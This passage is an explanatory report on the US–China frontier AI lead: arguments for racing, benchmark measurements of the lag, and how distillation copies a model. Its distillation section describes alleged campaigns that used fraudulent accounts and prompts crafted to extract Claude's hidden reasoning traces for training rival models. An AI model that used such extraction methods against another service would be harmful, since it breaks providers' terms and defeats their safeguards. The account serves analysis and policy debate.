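# Whether an eroding AI lead is a reason to accelerate

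## What is the use-it-or-lose-it argument about an AI lead?

The use-it-or-lose-it argument is that a company or country that leads in artificial intelligence, but expects its rivals to catch up, has to hurry. People who make it point out that AI leads tend to be short because rivals can imitate much of what a leader does. Some think the leader should develop AI as fast as it can to stay in front, while others think it should use its advantage for some decisive purpose before the advantage runs out. American executives, politicians and policy writers have argued along these lines since the early 2020s, nearly always with China as the rival. The argument bears on a current American dispute over whether the leading AI companies should slow down.

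The *frontier* means the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. A *lead* is how far ahead the leading developer is, usually stated as the number of months a rival needs to match it. For example, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and cheap model at the end of 2024, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that it came close to American models seven to ten months older. *Compute* is the chips and computing time that developers need to train, test and run models. Rivals cannot copy it the way they can copy an idea.

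*Distillation* is training one model on the answers of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a "student" learning by imitating a "teacher". The student's developer needs only the teacher's outputs and never sees its inner workings. Releasing an *open-weight model* gives away more, since anyone can download its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. *Erosion* is the shrinking of a lead through distillation, open-weight releases, published research, staff who change employers and the theft of files. *Pacing* means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than is possible, so that safety work can keep up.

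### The premises

Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. A lead at the frontier is valuable to whoever holds it.
2. The lead erodes whatever the leader does.
3. Slowing down loses it sooner.
4. The leader can turn the lead into something lasting, but only while the lead exists.

Few people in the debate deny that a lead has some value. Anthropic's favourite example is its own model Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected partners in April 2026 and which can find weaknesses in software and chain them into attacks without human help. *2028* (2026), Anthropic's policy paper on competition with China, reports that the developers of the Firefox browser used the model to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have had the first chance to use it against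 American infrastructure. This example covers only one model in one field, but it shows how a lead of a few months could matter.

The argument depends heavily on the premise that the lead will erode "whatever the leader does". A leader can keep its research secret, guard its files and cut off customers who seem to be collecting answers for distillation. If these measures make no difference, accelerating is the only defence left, but if they make a large difference, protecting the lead is an alternative to accelerating, and perhaps one that takes fewer resources.

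Slowing down loses the lead sooner so long as rivals do research of their own, but how much sooner is less clear. If a rival only copied and always stayed six months behind, it would have to slow down whenever the leader did, and the lead in months would not change. Real rivals both copy and invent. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying restraint in AI, models a follower that advances each month by its own research plus a fixed share of the remaining gap, which it closes by copying. Copying adds less as the gap closes because there is less left to copy, so a leader that stops entirely stays ahead for longer than its measured lead.

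That paper bases its figures on two estimates by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The leader is four to eight months ahead, and a follower would take about twelve months to catch up with a leader that has halted. For both estimates to hold, copying would have to supply between 58 and 94 percent of the follower's progress at the moment of the halt. The twelve-month figure is a judgement, and no leader has halted for long enough to test it. Still, if a lead can last about a year after a complete stop, a partial slowdown should use it up more gradually than the four-to-eight-month figure suggests.

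Advocates most often think a developer could make its lead last by using AI to help build better AI. The first to do this could pull away from its rivals instead of merely staying ahead. Others have in mind military superiority, or rules that a leader could impose on everyone else while it is strong enough to do so.

### Two conclusions with different needs

The *keep-moving argument* is the claim that a leader must develop at full speed because its lead erodes. It uses the premises about value, erosion and what the leader loses by slowing down. The fourth premise is unnecessary because a company that always stays six months ahead, and earns more every month for doing so, already has enough reason to develop at full speed.

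The use-it-or-lose-it argument assumes, though its supporters seldom say so, that speed can offset the erosion. But whatever a leader gains by hurrying can leak too, and a better model gives rivals better outputs to distill from. If a rival copies everything six months late, a leader that doubles its pace is still six months ahead. The capability gap doubles, because twice as much progress fits into those months, but the leader gains no time. Whether that counts as a success depends on why the lead was valuable. Military planners may care about the capability gap, while someone who wants time for safety testing cares about the months.

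Staying ahead also does not necessarily require full speed. The leader only has to move fast enough to keep the follower from closing the gap, and that speed may be well below the maximum.

The *act-now argument* is the claim that a leader must use its advantage for a decisive move before the advantage is gone. It assumes that the lead is valuable, that it is eroding, and that it can be converted into something lasting. The argument would stand even if slowing down had no drawbacks, because the deadline comes from the rivals' progress. In particular, it requires a move that works within months. A plan that takes three years to produce results is of little use to a leader with an eight-month lead, since the rival will have caught up by then.

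Moving fast may still be unwise. In *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz separates four claims that American advocates of racing tend to run together. They have to show that (1) some AI system could give a state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a superiority large enough to dominate all rivals, (2) American dominance would be good, (3) the United States can achieve it soon enough to justify the effort, and (4) the attempt remains its best option once China has reacted. Mateusz finds that advocates usually discuss only the fourth claim and assume the others.

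It is hard to argue both that the leader should accelerate to keep its lead and that it should make a decisive move before the lead disappears. If moving faster can preserve the lead, there is no deadline for a decisive move. If it can't, the only benefit of moving faster is whatever the leader can secure before the lead ends. Writers who argue for both usually expect AI to start improving itself within the next few years. They think the leader must be ahead when that happens, because its lead would then reinforce itself. The combined case is coherent, but it depends almost entirely on self-improvement arriving soon and favouring whoever is slightly ahead.

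### Who argues this way

The keep-moving version is the common one in Washington, usually as an objection to regulation. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, warned a Senate hearing in May 2023 that rules could slow American industry and let China or someone else progress faster. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, went further in 2024 and called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach human-level AI first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes that recommendation beside President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that the United States would lose its edge over China if it imposed a moratorium on AI development.

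The plainest version of the argument for acting now is *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. He compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) with the technical edge that let an American-led coalition destroy Iraq's army in a hundred-hour ground war. He adds that if AI progress becomes very rapid, "a lead of mere months could be decisive". He thinks a treaty between near-equals would break down because either side could gain too much by racing ahead, and he wants the United States to use its lead to enforce safety norms on everyone else, as it did with nuclear weapons. The Gulf War comparison is weaker than it looks because, by his own account, the coalition's lead was 20 to 30 years, so the parallel works only if AI compresses decades of military research into a year or so.

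Aschenbrenner also wants to "cash in" part of the lead by delaying for perhaps six months at a critical stage to get safety right. Both uses take time from the same lead, and a two-month lead would hardly be long enough for either.

The argument developed over two years in Amodei's writing. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) proposed that a coalition of democracies should seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one", by combining rapid scaling with a secure supply chain and blocking its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use that advantage to build military superiority and offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for their support.

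Amodei's essay on DeepSeek, three months later, makes a narrower argument. He reasoned that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls steeply every year, but companies spend the savings on smarter models, so total spending keeps rising. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to require millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. China would have such systems too if it could get the chips; otherwise the United States and its allies would have them alone, at least for a while. He said it was unclear whether such a world would last, but because AI can help to make smarter AI, he thought it possible that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He therefore argued for export controls on chips, which would leave Chinese companies with fewer chips without requiring American companies to go faster.

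In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic took the same reasoning further, describing 2026 as the likely "breakaway opportunity for American AI". It estimated that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, compared with at least several months at the time of writing, and warned that the opportunity would not necessarily last long. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* (2026) noted that the paper appeared during Trump's visit to China and while Congress was debating chip controls.

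Despite that urgency, the paper is only partly a call for speed. Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have stayed close because they smuggle chips, rent banned ones in foreign data centres and distil American models on a large scale. It therefore mainly recommends tighter, better-enforced export controls and measures to punish and prevent distillation. It also recommends promoting American AI abroad, which does call for speed, but in selling and adopting models rather than training them. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it sees no finish line, and it fears that close competition would push companies to release models without prudent testing. It rejects the idea that the lead erodes whatever the leader does, but thinks the chance to stop the erosion may be disappearing. The company also has a commercial interest, since the policies it asks for would hamper its Chinese competitors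 and help to sell its products.

Four months later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on the risks can catch up. He still cared who was ahead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes him as later insisting that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, would rather pause and negotiate with China, and if that failed would develop AI "as slowly as possible without losing". The belief that the lead matters has therefore led people to three positions: full speed, a moderate pace, and the slowest pace that keeps the lead. Chinese experts have noticed this common ground, and in Qi (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the state newspaper *Global Times* that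 also carries Johnson's remark, they describe both American camps as bent on containing China.

### What would settle it

How fast a lead erodes matters to both conclusions. The use-it-or-lose-it argument only works if the lead lasts longer than a few weeks, so that there is time to use it, but less than ten years, so that there is a reason to rush.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, argues that the main American advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, and that a research lead of a few months is minor by comparison. As AI does more of the research, more compute increasingly means more AI researchers and more experiments. If this is right, the United States could slow down and keep most of its advantage, provided its export controls hold.

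The benefits of a lead are harder to establish. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, simulated two competing economies to see when an early advantage fades and when it compounds. In a companion post of the same name, he reports that in 40 to 60 percent of cases the leader ended up with a hundred times the follower's income and was still pulling away. These percentages depend on the range of assumptions he chose, and he does not offer them as odds. A more informative result is that 96 percent of the runaway cases involved frontier AI speeding up its own progress, and lasting dominance was rare without it.

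Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that a lead in AI models turns into national power as quickly as the argument assumes. Ding (2026), in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, points to electricity, which changed armed forces over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He allows that self-improving AI could be different but gives that possibility little consideration, and Amodei's report that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer of 2026 makes it harder to dismiss. But Ding's main point is about how quickly armies and economies absorb a new capability, and faster progress in the laboratory does not refute it.

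Hurrying also carries risks. Rendall and colleagues warn that in a race, a rival may overtake the leader anyway, war may break out, and humanity may lose control of the systems it builds. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to respond to a bid for sole dominance with preventive sabotage, which would most affect the act-now plan. The keep-moving plan can undermine one of its own aims. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both value a lead partly because it leaves room for caution, and a company that skips two months of safety testing to protect a two-month lead gives up that room.

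## How big is the lead, and how is it measured?

Between July and November 2026, published estimates of the American lead over China ranged from a few weeks to nine months. Many of the analysts drew on the same public test results, but they disagreed because they chose different tests and converted scores into time in different ways.

### Turning a score into months

The simplest way to measure the lead is to pick one benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks, and count the time between the leader reaching a score and the rival reaching it. The answer depends heavily on the benchmark. For example, Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced its open-weight model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), found that K3 matched the best American models at writing efficient code for AI chips but was still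 behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old OpenAI model, on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

Composite indices combine many benchmarks to get round this problem. The research organisation Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from more than fifty, using item response theory, a statistical method also used to mark exams whose questions differ in difficulty. Epoch gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope (how sharply the results separate weak AI models from strong ones) and each AI model a single ability score, choosing the values that best predict all the known results. An AI model can therefore have a score without having taken every test, and the score takes each test's difficulty into account. On this scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.

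Government institutes run tests of their own, some of them private, and look for the older frontier model whose results a new rival matches.

A model's score can be converted into a lag in months by finding when the American frontier passed that score. Epoch AI gives Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, 157.33 points. That falls between the scores of two successive frontier models from OpenAI, GPT-5.3 Codex (156.22), released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.55), released on 5 March. Kimi K3 came 5.3 months after the first and 4.4 months after the second.

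The score gap implies a similar lead. The best American model in July was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with 162.48 points, 5.15 more than Kimi K3. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, a gain of 5.15 points takes 4.4 months. Non-reasoning models had improved by only 6 points a year, a rate at which the same gain would have taken ten months.

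Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.74 to 159.70. Comparing the two ends of that interval with Epoch's trend line for the frontier gives a lag of three to seven months.

### The American lead over China

The figures below come from the same calculation, using Epoch AI's scores for earlier models, each the best from China when it came out. For each model, the lower figure counts from the first American frontier model that was still ahead, and the higher figure counts from the last one that the Chinese model matched.

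| Chinese model | Released | ECI | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | September 2024 | 129.1 | 3.0 to 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 1.1 to 4.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 144.8 | 3.3 to 3.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 146.1 | 6.7 to 7.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.7 to 7.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max (Alibaba) | May 2026 | 153.6 | 5.2 to 6.0 |
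| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |

The lag fell most before the table begins. No Chinese model matched GPT-4 until May 2024, fourteen months after its release. The lag had fallen to a few months by January 2025, grew to about seven by the end of that year and has since fallen to about five. It may not have disappeared because copying yields less as a gap closes. Epoch AI also measured the lag for every day from 2023 to the end of 2025, treating scores less than a point apart as equal, and found an average of seven months and a minimum of four.

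Its daily average is higher than most of the figures in the table because a lag is smallest on the day a rival releases a model, then grows by a day every day until the next release. On 1 September 2026, when Epoch AI collected its scores, Kimi K3 was still the best Chinese model in the data, and the lag had grown to six or seven months.

The most careful test of Kimi K3 covered only hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran it jointly and published the results on 23 July as the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of their benchmarks, ExploitBench, tests whether a model can turn 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model of the month before.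 Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, a takeover in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the strongest models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the best American models reached step 28.5 on average.

UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary. Their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 is based on ExploitBench alone, and the simulated network has no defenders. They also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. The public gets those models with safeguards on, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so the practical gap for an ordinary attacker is probably smaller than the measured one.

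The two institutes published scores and a trend chart, which others have used to estimate the gap in time. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, an interview from 31 July, senior fellow Chris McGuire interpreted the results to mean that China lags by about six months in cyber skills. He estimated that it is six to eight months behind overall.

Some writers expected the gap to widen later in the year. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall behind by up to nine months because of export controls, China's immature chip technology and a crackdown on distillation. Nine months is the upper limit of a possible future gap, so it is compatible with a measured lag of five or six months.

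### Claims of near parity

Several widely quoted figures make the lead look almost gone. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index said that the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". The gap was 2.7 percent in March, a figure Caixin Global (2026) also reported. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (9 October 2026) cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of about 3 percent after DeepSeek released its V4.1 Flash model in September. Bloomberg's estimate had been about 15 percent earlier in the year, 9 percent in May and, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), 6 percent in June.

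A percentage gap between scores does not show how many months one model is behind another. Kimi K3's ECI score was 3.2 percent below Claude Fable 5's, but the model was more than four months behind. The percentage also depends on the scale. ECI has no natural zero, so a percentage of it means little. On a test with a maximum of 100, the best models bunch together near the top whether or not the followers are catching up.

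The measured lag also depends on the index. On the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, scaling01 found Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind, against 4.4 to 5.3 on ECI. Short coding problems and agentic tasks, in which a model carries out many steps by itself, make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 is good at both. Moonshot's own announcement had a similar slant, with 24 of its 35 benchmarks testing vision or agentic work and, according to scaling01, none testing serious mathematics. He regards the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness and ECI as a measure of general ability. The shorter lag is probably more relevant to a company choosing a coding assistant, and the longer one to a government worried about scientific or military research.

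Some claims of parity rely on measurements taken soon after a strong release. Six days after Kimi K3 appeared, Chow wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026) that the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". His newspaper, the *South China Morning Post*, belongs to Alibaba, whose new model was part of the story. Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index that month. By mid-September it was ninth, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models, according to *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* found Chinese models in the top five of the LMArena leaderboard, but none that had taken first place and kept it.

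The lags so far measure how long ago the leader was at the rival's present level. Anyone deciding how to use a lead needs to know how long the rival will take to reach the leader's present level, which can be a different number. scaling01 tried to forecast this for Claude Mythos Preview, counting from its limited release in April 2026. He estimated its ECI score at 161 and extended the Chinese trend line until it reached that level in March 2027, eleven months after the release, with a range of about nine to fourteen months. Moonshot's and Z.ai's own trend lines, which are steeper, gave just under nine months each. He used a provisional score for Kimi K3 that was almost two points below the one Epoch AI later published, so his forecasts are probably somewhat too long. They still suggest that after a large jump, a leader can expect rivals to take longer to reach its new level than the backward-looking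 lag of five months.

### Closed models over open-weight models

The lead of closed models over open-weight ones largely overlaps with the American lead over China, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Epoch AI measured this lead daily from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found that the best open-weight model was four months behind on average. Its earlier average, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

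Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag comes from a lenient rule. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 percent of them. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have a higher central score, the lag became six months. The average gap over the same period was 8 points, which is almost seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The same data therefore support any figure from four to seven months.

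The gap in hacking skill has narrowed. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AISI, compares two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones on 70 short tasks and on simulated network attacks. GLM-5.2, released by Z.ai in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the network attack described above, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025. It cautions that the new results do not show whether open-weight models will soon repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

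Other measures give similar results. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open-weight models at 54 points on 30 April, compared with 60 for GPT-5.5. A Mozilla report, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, estimated the lag at four months for Chinese open-weight models.

### The top American company over the next

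GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for 352 days after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the next-longest lead, at 98 days. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models between GPT-4 and June 2026, and their median time in first place was about seven weeks.

Those leads are between models, and a company's new model often overtakes its own previous one. Epoch AI's release dates show that OpenAI held first place three times between September 2024 and June 2026, for six to seven months each time, with Google ahead for two or three weeks in between. Anthropic took the lead on 9 June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, which scored less than one point above GPT-5.5 Pro. That gap equals about three weeks of progress at the frontier's usual speed and is well within the margin of error. An earlier version of the index, using data from June, had GPT-5.5 Pro slightly ahead. The order changed because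 Epoch AI recalculates old scores whenever it adds benchmarks and models.

The gaps behind these two companies were larger. Google's best score in mid-August was 157.12, just below Kimi K3's. By then the American lead over China came from Anthropic and OpenAI, so a slowdown that bound only those two would have affected most of it.

### What the scores leave out

Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, which raises its score more than its ability. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder on the public ones. If so, open-weight and Chinese models lag by longer than the public scores suggest.

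Unreleased models also distort measured gaps, since an index can only include models that outsiders can test. By the ECI, Anthropic's best public model on 28 May 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, was about three months behind OpenAI. But Anthropic's staff had been using a version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, and scaling01's estimate would put it level with OpenAI's best. The same problem affects comparisons between countries. One forum comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, put Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 less than two months behind by release dates, and about six months behind after allowing for Mythos Preview. This assumes that Moonshot released K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it. If Chinese companies also hold models back, the correction for unreleased models would be smaller.

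A model can also match the leader's score without being able to replace its product. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that hardly anyone used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. R1 has the shortest lag in the table above, so by this standard the index understates both how far behind China was in January 2025 and how much progress it has made since.

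Having a model is not enough to use it on a large scale. Kimi K3 is free to download, but McGuire points out that it needs advanced data-centre chips, almost all of them from American firms. scaling01 adds that in a real conflict it would matter how many copies each side could run and how fast. But many customers do not need the best model available. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on the platform OpenRouter in the 30 days to early October, according to China Daily, even though DeepSeek was still months behind the frontier by most of the measures above.

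## How much of a lead does distillation give away?

Distillation gives away part of a lead, but nobody has measured how many months it gives away. The usual estimate is of the compute a rival saves. A rival that trains on a stronger model's answers may need several times less compute to come close to it. American companies and security agencies say Chinese laboratories now do this on an enormous scale. Most independent researchers accept that the copying happens but disagree about how much of China's progress it explains.

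### How it works

A company that wants to copy a rival's model this way has four jobs to do:

1. Collect prompts, such as exam questions, programming tasks or conversations from its own customers.
2. Send the prompts to the stronger model, the teacher, and save the answers. The most useful answers include the reasoning trace, the working that the teacher writes out before it replies.
3. Throw away wrong or clumsy answers, often by having a model grade them.
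4. Train its own model, the student, on whatever is left.

In the last step the student predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.) The training program then adjusts the student's weights so that the token the teacher really wrote becomes more probable. Formally, it minimises

$$-\sum_t \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y_t* is the token at position *t* in the teacher's answer, and *p_S* is the probability the student gave it. Developers call this supervised fine-tuning, and they use it in the same way on answers that people wrote.

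The original method, from a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, extracts more from the teacher. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give Canberra 95 percent and Sydney 4 percent. A student that sees only the written answer learns "Canberra", while a student that sees all the probabilities also learns that Sydney is the most tempting mistake. In this version the training program minimises the difference between the two sets of probabilities, summed over every token *v* in the vocabulary:

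$$\sum_t \sum_v p_T(v)\,\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

Outsiders can rarely train on the full probabilities of a closed model. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the companies selling access to their models don't show customers these probabilities. What people now call distillation is therefore usually training on a model's text, though anyone can run an open-weight model and read its full probabilities.

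### What a student keeps

The clearest measurements come from DeepSeek, which used its reasoning model R1 to teach several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) collects the results. AIME and MATH are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. Active parameters are the weights a model uses for any one token.

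| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept 86 percent of the teacher's score on MATH, but much less on GPQA. Guessing on GPQA's four-option questions gets 25 percent, and the student scored 9 points above that, while the teacher scored 46 points above. Worked solutions to school-competition problems seem to teach a method that even a small model can learn, but science questions also require facts, and a small model can store fewer of them. Epoch AI sees a similar pattern in OpenAI's "mini" models, which often do worse than the full versions on tasks that depend on recalling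 knowledge.

DeepSeek needed little data for distillation. It used about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens in all, compared with the 14.8 trillion tokens it used to pre-train R1's base model.

In some ways, the experiment makes distillation look more effective than it is. Alibaba had already paid to pre-train the Qwen models, so the 4 billion tokens only added reasoning to models that could already write and answer questions. DeepSeek also had R1's complete reasoning traces, which American companies now hide from their customers. In one respect, though, the experiment is a better guide to what outsiders can do than Epoch AI suggests. Epoch AI describes it in a note as full-probability distillation, but DeepSeek trained the students by supervised fine-tuning on written answers, as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*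 (2025) also describes.

Epoch AI estimated how much pre-training compute a model would need to match a distilled model's scores without a teacher. It would need several times as much on GPQA and a hundred times as much or more on MATH. Those figures apply to single tests, and there is less evidence on broad ability. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but its developers also used other techniques, so distillation saved at most sixfold. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that the saving is several-fold.

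Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two of its Chinese competitors, MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai), combined. If distillation cut the compute a rival needs by a factor of four, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to two and a half. Epoch AI thinks companies short of compute probably cannot close the remaining gap, but might if someone found another breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

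### Where copying stops

A student that only imitates can approach its teacher without passing it. Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, give the student's quality after *n* distilled tokens as

$$g(n) = q_{max} - \frac{k}{n^t}$$

with *t* between 0 and 1 and *q_max* below the teacher's quality. Each extra token helps less than the one before, and no number of tokens closes the gap. They assume this ceiling and do not derive it, on the grounds that the teacher's answers contain no information that the teacher lacks. In practice developers do more than imitate. Lambert points out that Claude Sonnet was once ahead of Claude Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled it well from versions of Opus. A Chinese company could also overtake its teacher, but it would need good training methods of its own to do so.

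The largest of those methods is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The student has to make these attempts itself, which takes most of the compute used in reinforcement learning, so a file of Claude's answers can't replace them. Imitation also works less well on longer tasks. A student that makes a small mistake early in a hundred-step programming job soon reaches a situation that none of the teacher's examples cover. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives this weakness as one reason to doubt that rivals can cheaply recover a frontier model's value.

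DeepSeek has shown that a company can teach a model to reason without worked examples. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's researchers took a model fresh from pre-training and rewarded it mainly for correct final answers. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, just below the finished R1, and it beat R1 on GPQA by four points. The experiment was imperfect because the web pages in the pre-training data included many answers from OpenAI's models.

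*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues from this result that distilled answers mostly get a model started on a new kind of problem, and that reinforcement learning then produces the large gains. If Chinese laboratories lost access to American models, they could pay Chinese experts to write examples, as American companies already do with their own experts, but that would be slower and cost more. Zyphra distils other companies' models itself, so the author knows the practice well and has a reason to defend it.

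### The accusations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it said the three companies used resellers that spread requests over large networks of false accounts and mixed them with ordinary customers' traffic. It traced the campaigns through internet addresses, payment details and data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

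DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which produces a reasoning trace even when the real one is hidden. MiniMax was still collecting Claude's outputs when Anthropic released a new model, and it moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, so the leader's progress also gave a rival a better model to distill from.

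By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) names seven Chinese companies, including SenseTime, which bought transcripts from outside vendors.

| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May to July) |
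| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million (May to July) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

The September counts add up to about 190 million, but not all of these exchanges became training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's replies, and saved at least some of these conversations for training. Better detection may also explain part of the rise since February.

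The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, gives a lower total of at least 44.8 million exchanges and roughly 49,000 accounts in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from October. The total is lower because it adds Anthropic's February figures to those in a June letter about Alibaba but leaves out the September ones. The think tank warns that all of these figures are one company's allegations and that nobody has independently verified them.

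The accused companies have said little. Alibaba had not responded to *Global Times* by press time in June. It did not immediately respond to Reuters in September either, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). DeepSeek had already written in its R1 paper that its researchers did not intentionally include OpenAI's outputs in the pre-training data. That leaves open what they used afterwards in fine-tuning, where distilled answers have most of their effect.

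In the *Global Times* article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, calls the accusations a product of American anxiety about losing technological dominance and says the whole industry distils. SenseTime was among the companies Anthropic named three months later. Tian is right that the technique is ordinary, but Anthropic's complaint is about false accounts and the breach of its terms of service.

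### How much of the catching up it explains

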